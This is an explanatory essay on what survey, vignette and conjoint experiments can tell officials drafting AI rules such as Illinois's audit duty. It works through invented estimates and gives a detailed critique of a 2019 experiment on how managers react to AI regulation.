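# What survey experiments on decision-makers can and cannot tell designers of AI rules

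## Survey experiments and the question a rule designer asks

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign the information or question each respondent sees, so that they can attribute differences in the answers to what respondents saw. Political scientists adopted the method to study public opinion. *The Logic of the Survey Experiment Reexamined* (Gaines, Kuklinski and Quirk, 2007) credited it with being simple to run and avoiding some of the problems of ordinary surveys, but warned that it was "no panacea". The method appeals to governments drafting rules on artificial intelligence because nobody can observe how firms respond to a rule that does not exist yet, but researchers can describe the rule to the people who would have to respond and ask them what they would do.

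An official drafting a duty on AI developers to hire independent auditors wants to know whether firms will comply, withdraw their products, relocate or do nothing. Illinois enacted such a duty on July 6, 2026. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that large developers of the most advanced models must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest, and publish a redacted copy of the report. Other governments are considering similar duties, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. But until the Illinois audits begin, there is no record of compliance to consult.

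In the meantime, officials often get an ordinary survey. In late 2022, while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, a group of national AI initiatives asked 113 startups about it. According to appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), 16% would consider either giving up AI development or leaving the EU. That number is hard to use because it combines two quite different responses, and startups that would "consider" either one may not do it. The law firm Burges Salmon pointed out that the Act covers systems placed on the EU market wherever the developer is based, so a startup that moved abroad and kept its European customers would still have to comply. Every respondent was also asked about the same Act, so the answers cannot show which provisions led to the 16% figure or whether a lighter version would have lowered it.

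### Three kinds of experiment

Random variation addresses that last problem. In a vignette experiment, researchers describe a short hypothetical case and vary its details at random. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, sent a questionnaire to German firms and asked managers to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Half of the questionnaires described standardised work, such as data maintenance, and half described work that calls for judgement, such as individual recommendations. Managers then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely their company was to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee. The average rating for standardised work was about 3.2. The average for work that calls for judgement was 0.54 points lower, after adjusting for firm and respondent characteristics. That difference is the treatment effect, the average change in an outcome caused by seeing one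 version of the information instead of another.

A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Respondents choose between options, or rate them, and every attribute of each option varies at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority either to governments or to technology firms, and worked at either the national or the international level. Respondents picked safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, roughly four times the gap on either of the other attributes. (Researchers call a difference of this kind, averaged over the other attributes, an average marginal component effect, or AMCE.)

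Field experiments take place in a real setting, often among people who do not know they are being studied. A regulator could run one by reminding a random half of the firms it covers of an audit duty, then counting how many in each half filed a report. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) explain that the design is appealing because it combines random assignment with a real-world setting.

Randomisation in the German study supports a causal claim about managers' answers, but not about their later actions. Chance alone decided which managers read about which kind of work, so the two groups should be alike, on average, in everything else, including their liking for AI and their tendency to choose high numbers. Managers may also have pictured different tools when they read "AI applications", as Rost and Stephany admit, but this does not bias the comparison if those pictures are spread evenly across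 the groups. The difference between the groups' answers therefore measures the effect of the description. However, no manager hired or rejected anybody, and a real decision would also depend on wages, implementation costs, the applicants available and regulation, which the scenario left out.

Some of the error in hypothetical answers cancels. If every manager overstates their willingness to use AI by half a point, the overstatement disappears when the researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. But if managers overstate more when the work looks simple, the difference in overstatement stays in the estimate, even with random assignment.

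### From the text of a rule to its effect

A rule changes what firms do only through a chain of events, and a survey can observe some of them much better than others.

Someone in the firm first has to learn that the rule exists. This is close to a formality for the Illinois act, since very few companies are large enough to fall under it, but not for a broad law. The AI news site ActuIA reported that 65% of the startups in the 2022 survey had known of the AI Act beforehand, with the Netherlands highest at 89%. Researchers can measure awareness with such surveys, though firms that agree to answer questions about a law are probably more likely than others to have heard of it. A survey experiment skips this step, because the researchers tell every respondent about the rule.

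Next, the firm makes the scope decision, judging whether the rule applies to it. Illinois sets numerical thresholds, applying the duty to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. The AI Act relies far more on categories, which makes the judgement difficult. The European Commission had assumed that 5% to 15% of AI systems would count as high-risk, but among the startups the figure was 33% to 50%, depending on how those that were unsure are counted. The startups may have understood their products better than the Commission did. They may also have misread the draft or answered strategically, and appliedAI did go on to recommend narrower criteria. A survey can study the scope decision if it asks respondents to classify their own systems, but not if its vignette begins by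 stating that the company must obtain an audit.

Vignette and conjoint experiments are strongest for studying the choice inside the organisation. Researchers can change the cost of the audit, its frequency or the penalty for skipping it, and measure how the stated choice changes. Even here, one person is answering for a company in which lawyers, engineers and a board may all have a say.

A firm that chooses to comply with a rule must also be able to do so. The Illinois act calls for auditors with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objected that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". California has begun to build one. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports a state registry for AI auditors and a framework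 for independent verification organisations. A manager can sincerely answer "very likely to comply" and still find nobody to hire. A survey can collect managers' guesses about such obstacles, but it can't measure the obstacles directly.

A rule's effect also depends on inspection and penalties. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act, through civil suits. Penalties run up to $1 million for an initial violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to be covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Researchers can put those figures into a vignette and record how respondents react, but survey answers cannot show whether the attorney general will sue or how a board will behave once the letter arrives.

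The last link is adjustment over time. Respondents think about their own firm, but a real rule applies to all firms at once. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a research network on governance and politics, gives the example of a training scheme that helps a small group of workers into skilled jobs. The scheme might do little on average if every worker took part, because the number of such jobs is limited. Auditors could be scarce in the same way. A survey taken once, before the rule exists, cannot track these effects.

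Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of covered firms learn of a rule, 70% of those conclude that it applies to them, 80% of those decide to comply, and 75% of those manage it. About 40% of covered firms then comply (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). A survey whose vignette explains the rule and states that it applies would put compliance at 80%, even if every respondent answered honestly, because it measures only the decision to comply.

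### Populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts

External validity is how far a result holds for people, treatments, outcomes and settings other than those studied. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, give the idea a formal shape that suits a rule designer well, because it begins by asking what the study is supposed to be about. An experiment estimates

E over P of [ Y(T = 1, c) − Y(T = 0, c) ],

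the average difference in outcome Y with and without treatment T, among the people P who took part, in context c. The official wants the same expression with a star on every part:

E over P\* of [ Y\*(T\* = 1, c\*) − Y\*(T\* = 0, c\*) ].

Here P\* is the set of firms that the rule will cover, T\* is the rule as enacted, Y\* is what those firms do, and c\* is where and when the rule will operate. A good experiment can still mislead if its participants, treatment, outcome or setting differ from these.

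Discussions of survey experiments usually start with who took part. Rost and Stephany contacted 11,748 firms and analysed answers from 1,435, with large firms over-represented. Egami and Hartman show that reweighting can correct for a skewed sample if the researchers have measured whatever influences both who takes part and how strongly the treatment affects them. No reweighting is needed if the effect is the same for everyone, and Rost and Stephany's German data contain no clear sign that it differed by firm size or sector. An audit duty like the one in Illinois poses a harder problem because it covers too few developers to fill the arms of an experiment, so any survey experiment about them would have to use other respondents.

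As a treatment, a paragraph in a questionnaire is a poor substitute for a statute, which arrives with legal advice, guidance and press coverage. The statute may also change before it takes effect. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York's legislature passed an audit requirement much like the one in Illinois, but it was dropped during months of negotiation. An experiment on the original text would have estimated responses to a duty that never took effect. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* also warns that respondents who already know the information may show no effect, because the control group has in practice received the treatment. Executives who have followed an AI bill for a year probably already know what the experiment would tell them.

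Nearly all of these studies measure answers to survey questions, while the official cares about actions, such as signing a contract with an auditor or taking a product off the market. Using the estimate to predict those actions requires the strong assumption that the treatment shifts answers and actions by the same amount. EGAP cites work by Boas and colleagues, who ran survey and field experiments in the same setting and found very different effects of information about corruption on support for incumbent politicians. An intention recorded this month may also be a poor guide to compliance three years later.

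A single study may be unable to detect differences between contexts. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents in five of their seven countries favoured international over national regulation of AI, whereas Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. If they had surveyed only Germany and Britain, their data would not have shown these differences. Egami and Hartman distinguish a population problem from a context problem by whether the sample contains the relevant variation. Suppose firms respond to an audit duty only where a regulator is active. Researchers can reweight a sample that includes firms with and without an active regulator to match the target, but if no firm in the sample has an active regulator, they must rely on theory or outside evidence.

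Statistical adjustment can sometimes correct for differences in population and context after the fact. Egami and Hartman argue that mismatched treatments and outcomes are much harder to fix once the data are in, so anyone commissioning such a study does better to insist on realistic wording and some behavioural measure before the questionnaire goes out. Whatever the design, as Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) note in *External Validity*, nobody can verify an inference about the future at the time of the study.

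### What the official wants the study for

How much any of this matters depends on how the official uses the results. If the aim is only to learn what people believe or prefer, the gap between what they say and what they do mostly stops mattering, though the usual worries about who answered and how frankly remain. Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that citizens put safety ahead of innovation is evidence of this sort. So are the expectations that Rost and Stephany collected before their experiment began, when 31.3% of the firms that saw a need for entry-level staff expected AI to reduce such hiring over the next two years. That percentage describes managers' own judgement about AI's effect and does not come from random assignment.

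Ranking designs requires a stronger assumption. An official choosing between annual and biennial audits needs the options to come out in the same order in firms' conduct as in their survey answers, though the size of the differences need not match. The ranking will still hold if firms exaggerate their readiness to comply by about the same amount for each design. It also depends on what respondents are asked and who they are. Executives asked which audit they prefer may well choose the weakest, which may not be the one they would comply with most fully. In the seven-country study, respondents with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did.

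The official began with the most demanding use, forecasting the size of a response. This requires every starred term to match, or a defensible correction where one does not, and estimates for the links of the chain that no respondent can report on. Barabas and Jerit (2010) observed that researchers who use survey experiments tend to assume that a significant effect reveals the direction, "if not the rough magnitude", of what would happen in the real world. A forecast needs that magnitude. Rost and Stephany note that even their count of firms that expect to hire less does not give the number of jobs, because a few firms that expand a great deal could offset many small cuts.

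## How answers to described cases become estimates

Forecasting a rule's effect requires an estimate of its size, which researchers get from a survey experiment by comparing the average answers of randomly formed groups. The following invented example shows how this comparison works and where it can mislead. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an audit requirement would stop companies from launching an AI product. Researchers recruit 1,000 product managers and ask them to imagine that their company has built a tool that ranks job applicants.

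### A vignette, step by step

The researchers first choose attributes, the features of the case that will vary, and the levels each attribute can take. They choose two attributes. The company must either assess the tool itself or hire an outside auditor, and the fine for breaking the rule is either low or high. That makes four versions of the vignette. The rest of the text stays the same, because researchers cannot separate the effects of changes that always occur together. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto describe an immigration experiment in which an immigrant's face, name and country of origin in a news article all changed together, so it was impossible to tell which of the three had influenced respondents.

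A computer then assigns 250 managers at random to each version, and every manager answers the same question: would your company launch the tool? The shares answering yes are:

| | Low fine | High fine |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Outside audit | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Effect of the audit | −0.02 | −0.26 |

The estimated effect of requiring an outside audit is the share of managers who would launch under that rule minus the share who would launch under self-assessment. The audit requirement lowers the share by 2 percentage points when the fine is low and by 26 points when it is high. The researchers pool the two fine levels to get a single figure. Of the 500 managers who read about an outside audit, 320 (0.64) would launch, compared with 390 (0.78) of the 500 who read about self-assessment. The pooled effect is −0.14, with a standard error of about 0.028 and a 95% confidence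 interval from roughly −0.20 to −0.08.

A regression gives the same figures. Code each answer as 1 for yes and 0 for no, code each attribute as 1 for the outside audit or the high fine and 0 otherwise, and the fitted equation is

launch = 0.80 − 0.02 × audit − 0.04 × high fine − 0.24 × (audit × high fine).

The last coefficient is the interaction, the extra drop when an outside audit is combined with a high fine. Interactions are harder to estimate than average effects. This one has a standard error of about 0.055, almost twice that of the pooled effect, so a study big enough to detect an average effect may still be too small to establish whether the effect depends on the fine.

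### A paired conjoint

Real rules have more than two features. Legislators also decide how often audits take place, who sees the report, which agency enforces the duty and which firms are exempt, so the number of possible rules grows quickly. In one experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues described imaginary US presidential candidates by eight attributes, which allowed 186,624 different candidates. Their 311 respondents judged only 1,733 pairs. An experiment of that size cannot compare every version with every other, so the researchers set all the attributes at random and average over those they are not examining.

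In an experiment on AI rules, a manager would see two draft rules side by side in a table with one row per attribute. The computer would draw each entry separately, so the first rule might combine an annual outside audit with a low fine, and the second a self-assessment every two years with a high fine. The manager would pick a rule, perhaps rate both on a scale, and move on to the next pair. In the candidate experiment, each respondent judged six pairs. Hainmueller and colleagues also shuffled the order of the rows between respondents so that no attribute always came first, but kept it fixed for each person to make the tables easier to read.

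The researchers build a dataset with one row for every rule shown. A manager who judged six pairs contributes twelve rows, each marked 1 if the manager chose that rule and 0 if not. The estimated effect of an outside audit is the average mark for rules that include one minus the average mark for rules that do not.

That difference estimates the AMCE. Write *a* for the other attributes of the rule in question and *b* for all the attributes of the rule it competes with. Then the AMCE of changing one attribute from level t0 to level t1 is

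AMCE(t1, t0) = Σ over all (a, b) of E[ Y(t1, a, b) − Y(t0, a, b) ] × p(a, b).

Y is 1 if a respondent would choose the rule and 0 otherwise, and E averages over respondents. The brackets compare a respondent's choice when the rule includes the outside audit with their choice when it doesn't, keeping the rest of the rule and its competitor the same. Nobody can observe both choices for one person at one moment. The formula averages this comparison over every combination of the remaining attributes, weighting each combination by p(a, b).

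Simple subtraction recovers this quantity under three assumptions. First, a respondent's choice in one pair must not depend on the pairs they saw before. This assumption would fail if, for example, a manager who had just read about a ruinous fine found a moderate one mild. Researchers can check it by estimating the effects separately for each round. In a second experiment, on immigrants seeking admission to the United States, the penalty for using an interpreter rather than speaking fluent English ranged from 0.13 to 0.19 across five rounds, close to the pooled figure of 0.16. Second, the choice must not depend on which option is on the left. Third, the researchers must have randomised the attributes and given every combination they want to study some chance of appearing. The estimate is a valid description of managers' stated choices whether they weigh costs carefully or follow a rule of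 thumb, so researchers don't need a theory of how people decide.

Researchers sometimes rule out combinations that make no sense. In the immigration experiment, for example, doctors always had at least two years of college. Education and occupation are then no longer independent, so the researchers have to estimate the effect of education within each occupation and take a weighted average. The estimated effect of having little schooling also no longer covers doctors, since no respondent saw a doctor with little schooling.

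The rows in the dataset are not independent, because choosing one rule in a pair means rejecting the other, and a manager who dislikes audits in the first pair will probably dislike them in the sixth. Hainmueller and colleagues warn that a regression's default standard errors are therefore likely to be badly wrong. They recommend clustering the standard errors by respondent, which allows any correlation among one person's answers but assumes that different people's answers are independent. This works well with several hundred respondents. For smaller samples they suggest a bootstrap, which re-estimates the effect many times on respondents drawn at random, with replacement, from the original sample.

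### Which rules count in the average

The weights p(a, b) can change the result a great deal even when the managers' answers stay the same. In the invented vignette, half of the managers read about a low fine and half about a high one, so the pooled effect of −0.14 gives −0.02 and −0.26 equal weight. If 90% of the rules governments might realistically adopt carry the low fine, the average effect over realistic rules is 0.9 × (−0.02) + 0.1 × (−0.26) = −0.044, less than a third as large. With this sample, its confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.02, so the researchers could no longer be sure that the audit has any effect on average.

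Most researchers leave the weights equal. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai reviewed conjoint articles published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% gave every level of every attribute the same chance of appearing. They call the resulting quantity the uniform AMCE and contrast it with a population AMCE, which weights each profile by how common it is in the population of interest.

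The two estimates differ only when the effect of one attribute depends on the others and the population of interest is far from uniform. In the example, the audit's effect is 0.24 lower under a high fine than under a low one, and the share of rules with a high fine falls from 0.50 in the experiment to 0.10 in reality, a change of −0.40. Multiplying −0.24 by −0.40 gives 0.096, the gap between −0.14 and −0.044.

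De la Cuesta and colleagues show how much the choice of weights can change an estimate, using an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of political candidates. With uniform weights, being a woman changed a congressional candidate's chance of selection by −0.09 percentage points, effectively zero. But two-thirds of the hypothetical Republicans were neutral on abortion or pro-choice, compared with 3 of the 296 Republican legislators then in Congress. When de la Cuesta and colleagues simulated the experiment with realistic candidates, using a model fitted to the original answers, women had a disadvantage of 1.98 points as Republicans and an advantage of 5.69 points as Democrats. Uniform weights had hidden both effects by giving so much influence to unrealistic candidates. Party alone accounted for less than a fifth of the difference between the uniform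 estimate and the estimate for Democrats. The rest came from many other attributes, including positions on security policy. For presidential candidates, the weights made little difference because the effect of gender barely depended on the candidates' other attributes.

Researchers can reweight the answers after the survey, but this reduces precision. In the invented example, each low-fine answer gets a weight of 1.8 and each high-fine answer 0.2. By the usual formula, 1,000 answers weighted this way give about the same precision as 610 equally weighted ones. De la Cuesta and colleagues prefer to build the realistic distribution into the design. One of their proposals is to split the attribute of main interest evenly and draw the rest from their real-world distribution. Here, half of the managers would read about an outside audit, and nine in ten would read about a low fine. Only 100 managers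 would then see the high fine, too few to measure the 26-point effect accurately.

Choosing frequencies is harder for AI rules than for members of Congress, because there is no list of future rules to take them from. Where no natural population exists, de la Cuesta and colleagues advise checking how the result changes under several plausible distributions. In the invented example, if q is the share of rules with a high fine, the average effect of the audit is −0.02 − 0.24q. For an official who has already decided on a high fine, the relevant estimate is −0.26 rather than an average.

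### What a forced choice leaves out

Managers in the vignette could say that their company would not launch, but a respondent who has to pick one of two draft rules cannot reject both. So respondents choose exactly half of the rules they see, however good or bad the rules are.

If every share in the invented table were 0.30 lower, an average of 41% of managers would launch the tool instead of 71%, a difference that would matter to regulators. But if the managers still ranked the four rules in the same order, their choices between pairs would be identical. Similarly, the 12-point lead of safety-first proposals in Lundgren and Tallberg's study does not show how many respondents want AI regulation at all.

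Ratings can supply some of the information missing from forced choices. In the presidential experiment, candidates who earned $5.1 million a year received slightly lower ratings than those who earned $32,000, but won about as many head-to-head choices. Asking for a yes or no on each option is simpler. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared five formats by asking Swiss citizens to judge applications for naturalisation. In four of the formats, respondents accepted or rejected each applicant, so the acceptance rate could vary. Only the fifth forced a choice. The paired conjoint came closest to how Swiss voters had decided in real referendums. For a compliance question, a yes or no on each rule is the better format, because the official needs to know the level of compliance as well as the difference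 between rules.

### Why an AMCE is not a majority preference

A negative AMCE for outside audits does not show that most managers oppose them. In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) prove that the AMCE can point in the opposite direction from what the majority prefers, even when every respondent is individually rational.

A feature can have a negative AMCE even if most respondents would choose it when everything else is equal. Suppose 40 of 100 managers choosing between draft rules strongly dislike outside audits and always pick the rule without one. The other 60 mildly prefer an audit but care more about the fine, so they always pick the rule with the lower fine and choose the audit when the fines are equal. Consider the pairs in which only one rule requires an audit, with fines drawn at random so that they are equal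 in half of the pairs. The 60 managers choose the audit in that half. In the other half, they choose it only when it comes with the lower fine, which happens half of the time. The rule with the audit therefore gets an average of 30 + 15 = 45 votes out of 100. Once the pairs in which the rules do not differ on audits are included, the AMCE is −0.05.

Defenders of the AMCE accept this arithmetic but dispute what follows from it. They say the AMCE measures an attribute's effect on the share of votes an option can expect, which is what most election researchers study. They also say strength of feeling belongs in such a measure because real options are bundles of attributes. For example, most voters might prefer a right-handed candidate to an otherwise identical left-handed one, but handedness would hardly ever change a vote when the candidates also differ in other ways. A count of preferences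 would make handedness look decisive, while its AMCE would be close to zero. They add that a positive average treatment effect of any kind does not imply that most people respond positively.

Each side is right about a different question. An official who wants to know how many products companies will launch needs a change in shares, such as the −0.14 in the vignette, whatever mix of strong and weak reactions produced it. But telling a parliamentary committee that most firms support outside audits requires knowing how many respondents prefer them, all else equal. A typical conjoint gives each respondent too few choices to establish that, so the researchers would have to ask directly.

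### What respondents read into a description

Random assignment can't guarantee that a vignette changes only the belief the researchers meant to change. For that, all versions of the vignette must also leave respondents with the same beliefs about everything in the background, a condition that Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) call information equivalence in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. If the versions don't, the difference in answers mixes the effect of the attribute the researchers varied with the effects of whatever else respondents inferred from it.

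Three researchers surveyed 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and randomly varied whether it was described as a democracy. They then asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, including its region, wealth, religion, trade and alliances. In the plainest version of the vignette, the two groups gave different answers to all ten background questions. People who read "democracy" pictured a richer, more Christian country that was friendlier to the United States. This was a reasonable inference, since democracies do tend to have those features, but it meant the experiment no longer isolated the effect of democracy.

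A law's name can have the same effect on managers. If they read that a tool falls under the EU's AI Act, they may also assume active regulators, expensive lawyers and a hostile political climate, while the phrase "a new reporting rule" suggests none of these. An experiment that shows managers the text of a named law therefore measures their reaction to all these assumptions together. In the invented vignette, managers may also take an outside audit and a high fine as a sign that the government is serious about enforcement, so some of the 26-point drop may be a response to inspections that the vignette doesn't describe.

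Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Asking respondents to treat the scenario as abstract did not help. Stating background details explicitly made beliefs about those details and closely related ones more similar, but did not change how uneven other beliefs were. Describing the attribute as the result of chance worked best. In that version, the country's president either survived an assassination attempt or died in it and the army took over.

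For an AI rule, researchers could use the second remedy by stating the inspection rate and the cost of compliance in every version. The third would need something like a lottery, in which the regulator draws the firms that must hire an outside auditor. An experiment on subsidised childcare that Dafoe and colleagues also examined shows the limits of this remedy. Respondents who read that an employer offered the subsidy made assumptions about what sort of firm it was. Awarding places by lottery reduced the difference in assumptions but did not remove it, possibly because winners supposed that there were many places and losers that there were few. Researchers therefore need to state the odds too. Few regulators would assign audits by lottery, so researchers who used one would also be describing a somewhat different rule.

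Whether a vignette should name the law depends on what the official wants to learn. If the question is how firms will react when a government announces a particular law, the vignette should include the name, because firms will react partly to the law's reputation. If the official is choosing between clauses, the reputation makes it harder to isolate each clause's effect. In either case, researchers can check what respondents assumed by asking about things the clause could not have changed, such as how many inspectors the regulator already employs. If the answers differ between groups that should differ only in the type of audit, the estimate includes the effect of something besides the audit.

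## What managers said they would do under AI rules

In August 2019, Lee, Larsen and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the audit example, but with real managers instead of imaginary ones. For *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019), they showed more than a thousand US managers short texts about AI regulation and asked what their companies would do over the following year. They believed their study was the first of its kind, and it is still the most direct experimental evidence on how managers react to AI rules. It is also dated, because they collected the answers three years before ChatGPT and well before the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

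### The 2019 experiment

The researchers collected 2,610 responses through SurveyMonkey Audience, an online panel. They excluded people who were not managers (about a fifth of responses), people from businesses with fewer than 50 employees (a third), people who admitted to not paying full attention, and the fastest 1% of respondents. That left 1,245 managers, executives and owners, of whom 42.5% worked in healthcare, pharmaceuticals or biotech, 38.9% in retail or wholesale, and 18.6% in automotive, transport and distribution.

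A computer assigned each manager to one of five groups of roughly 250. Everyone first read the same paragraph, which said that early adopters of AI were already benefiting and that 47% of companies had at least one AI capability. The control group then read that AI's potential was vast but that managers would need to think about strategy, explainability, biased data, safety and privacy. The other four groups instead read a second paragraph about law.

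The main question was in how many business processes the company would adopt AI over the following year, from 0 to "10 or more". The average answer was 3.4. The table gives each group's difference from the control group, adjusted for manager and firm characteristics, including whether the firm already used AI.

| Text | What managers read | Change in planned processes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
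| General law | The proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act would make firms disclose how they build and train AI systems and report the systems' effects to a government agency | −0.55 | 0.26 |
| Agency rules | The plans of the federal agency that regulates the manager's own industry | −0.39 | 0.25 |
| Existing law | Negligence, employment and civil rights law already apply to companies that use AI | −0.62 | 0.25 |
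| Data privacy | California's new privacy act takes effect in 2020, and other states will probably follow | −0.44 | 0.20 |

Lee and colleagues emphasised the first row, a cut of 0.55 processes. That is 16% of the average answer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a cut of about 0.04 to one of about 1.06, or 1% to 31%. The average covers the whole sample, including the managers who had read about regulation. Compared with the control group's average, which works out at about 3.8, the cut is nearer 15%.

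The third row is more instructive than the first because its managers read only about laws that already bound their companies, yet they trimmed their plans by at least as much as the managers who read about the new bill. So the experiment measured how managers respond when their attention is drawn to legal risk, whether or not the law has changed. Passing a statute does draw attention, but it also creates duties, costs and penalties, and the attention may fade long before the duties do. An official therefore can't treat the 16% as the effect of enacting the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

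Lee and colleagues were more hopeful. They argued that if existing law deters managers as much as a new statute would, clearer rules might increase the number of firms that adopt AI. This is possible, but they cannot test it with their data because no group read about a law that resolved an existing uncertainty. The managers who read about negligence and civil rights also did not report whether they feared the uncertainty or the liability itself.

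### Budgets, strategy and ethics

Lee and colleagues found no fall in the dollar budgets that managers wrote down for AI, even though managers planned to use it in fewer processes. For the general law, the estimated change in budgets was almost exactly zero.

That estimate is too imprecise to be reassuring. Its confidence interval runs from a cut of more than half to more than a doubling, so a 16% fall in spending could easily have gone undetected. Managers typed in the amounts, and the researchers suspected that some had answered in thousands of dollars. The geometric mean budget was around $12,800, though more than half of the managers worked for businesses with at least 500 employees. When the researchers kept only the 813 managers who had entered $10,000 or more, the estimated effect of the general law became positive but was still not significant. Selecting people by their answers also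 weakens the experiment, because the texts may have influenced who gave a low figure.

Managers also divided the budget among six categories by percentage, which avoids the confusion about units. The general law raised the share for developing an AI strategy by 3.0 percentage points, from an average of 14.6%. The agency and existing-law texts raised it by 2.2 and 2.7 points, though less clearly, and the privacy text hardly changed it. The shares for training current staff and for software from outside vendors fell. Lee and colleagues wrote that regulation induces firms to "think". But the shares had to add up to 100, so they show only how managers would split the money. If the total shrank, a larger share for strategy could be the same number of dollars.

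On average, the texts did not change how managers rated their plans for joint research, patents or new AI products. But the general-law text increased the stated intention to file patents in healthcare and reduced it in retail. All four texts made managers attach more importance to safety, and the existing-law and privacy texts did the same for data security. Those two texts also made managers somewhat more likely to plan to hire other managers.

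These answers could describe a company that slows its rollout of AI but keeps its AI budget and spends more of it on planning. They could also come from managers who had just read about legal risk and chose "strategy" and "safety" because those seemed prudent. A better budget question would have helped distinguish these explanations, because managers at a company that is really pausing to plan should be able to say what it will spend.

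The main tables contain 23 outcomes for each of the four texts, or 92 estimates, not counting breakdowns by industry or firm size. Thirteen are significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce four or five. Seven of the thirteen concern the importance of ethical issues and three concern planned AI use, so those two findings deserve the most confidence, while the single significant result on budgets deserves less.

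### What the 2019 data can and cannot rank

All four regulation texts reduced the number of processes in which managers planned to use AI. A rough calculation that pools the four groups' unadjusted results gives a reduction of about 0.44 processes, with a standard error of 0.20. This overall reduction is the best-supported finding in the study.

Lee and colleagues also concluded that industry-specific rules deter adoption less than a general law does, and advised regulators to adapt rules to each industry where possible. The evidence for that conclusion is much weaker. Only the general-law estimate was significantly different from zero, but it differs from the agency estimate by just 0.17 processes, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.25. Reliably detecting a gap of this size would have required more than 4,000 managers for each text.

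Managers in the agency group read about different kinds of rules depending on their industry. Healthcare managers read that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to approve both AI products before sale and later changes to their algorithms. Retail managers read that the Federal Trade Commission would probably make them assess and disclose the effects of their systems. Automotive managers read that the road safety agency regarded its own standards as a barrier to self-driving cars and preferred voluntary guidance, which is closer to deregulation. Averaging results across the three industries therefore mixes the effect of who regulates with the effect of how strict the rules are.

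The effects varied by industry. In retail, the agency text cut planned AI use by roughly a quarter, about as much as the general law did. In healthcare it had almost no effect, even though approval before sale is a much heavier duty than disclosure. Healthcare managers have long dealt with the FDA, so perhaps the text told them little they did not know. The same text raised their AI budgets by an estimated factor of 3.6, which is not credible as a forecast and suggests that the budget answers were very noisy. In the automotive group, no text had a significant effect on AI use. Lee and colleagues linked this to the agency's light regulation, but only about 46 automotive managers read each text, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

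The control text also complicates the main result. The control group read about bias, safety and privacy, so the experiment compares a text about law with a text about ethical problems. This probably makes the effect on ethical concerns look smaller than it would against a neutral text. It is unclear which way the control text shifts the effect on AI adoption. The mention of risks may have discouraged the control group, but its members also read that AI's potential was vast, and the other groups did not. The texts therefore differ in encouragement as well as in law, so information equivalence fails.

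Managers took about 7.3 minutes on average to read the text and answer more than twenty questions about AI, plus others about themselves and their companies. Some answers look careless. More than a fifth of managers reported annual revenue below $1 million, although the sample included only businesses with at least 50 employees, which would mean less than $20,000 per employee. Some may have been thinking of their own branch. About three-quarters also reported that their business already used each of machine learning, computer vision and language processing, far above the 47% of companies in the opening paragraph that had even one AI capability. Careless answers usually add noise and hide effects, so they are not a reason to think the cut in planned adoption was spurious, but they do make the division of the sample by revenue hard to trust.

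That division matters because the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have covered only firms with at least $50 million in annual receipts or personal data on more than a million consumers. The description managers read left out these thresholds and said the requirements applied to firms "using or selling AI-related products". The general law cut planned AI use by about 0.21 on a logarithmic scale in firms with revenue under $10 million, and by a statistically insignificant 0.12 in larger ones. Taken at face value, the deterrent effect was concentrated in firms that the bill would not have covered unless they held a great deal of personal data. But the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the standard error of either, so the data don't establish that small firms reacted more strongly. Either way, many managers read a description that wrongly implied the bill would cover their firms.

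### From working paper to journal article

Lee and colleagues described their findings more cautiously as they revised their paper. In a September 2019 draft, they wrote that "AI regulation generally reduces the rate of adoption of AI technologies". By November, they had replaced "AI regulation" in that claim with "information about AI regulation". The September summary also reported that firms would spend more on strategy at the expense of hiring technical or lower-skilled workers. In the November results for the whole sample, however, the texts about regulation had no significant effect on any group of workers other than managers.

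The journal version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), leads with the ethical questions and presents a trade-off in which information about regulation makes managers care more about safety, privacy, bias and transparency but less inclined to adopt AI. The new title refers to what managers think and intend, while the old one referred to how firms behave. The abstract no longer mentions patents, firm size or the milder effect of agency rules. The article appeared online in April 2022 and in print in March 2024, but neither date shows when the managers answered the survey.

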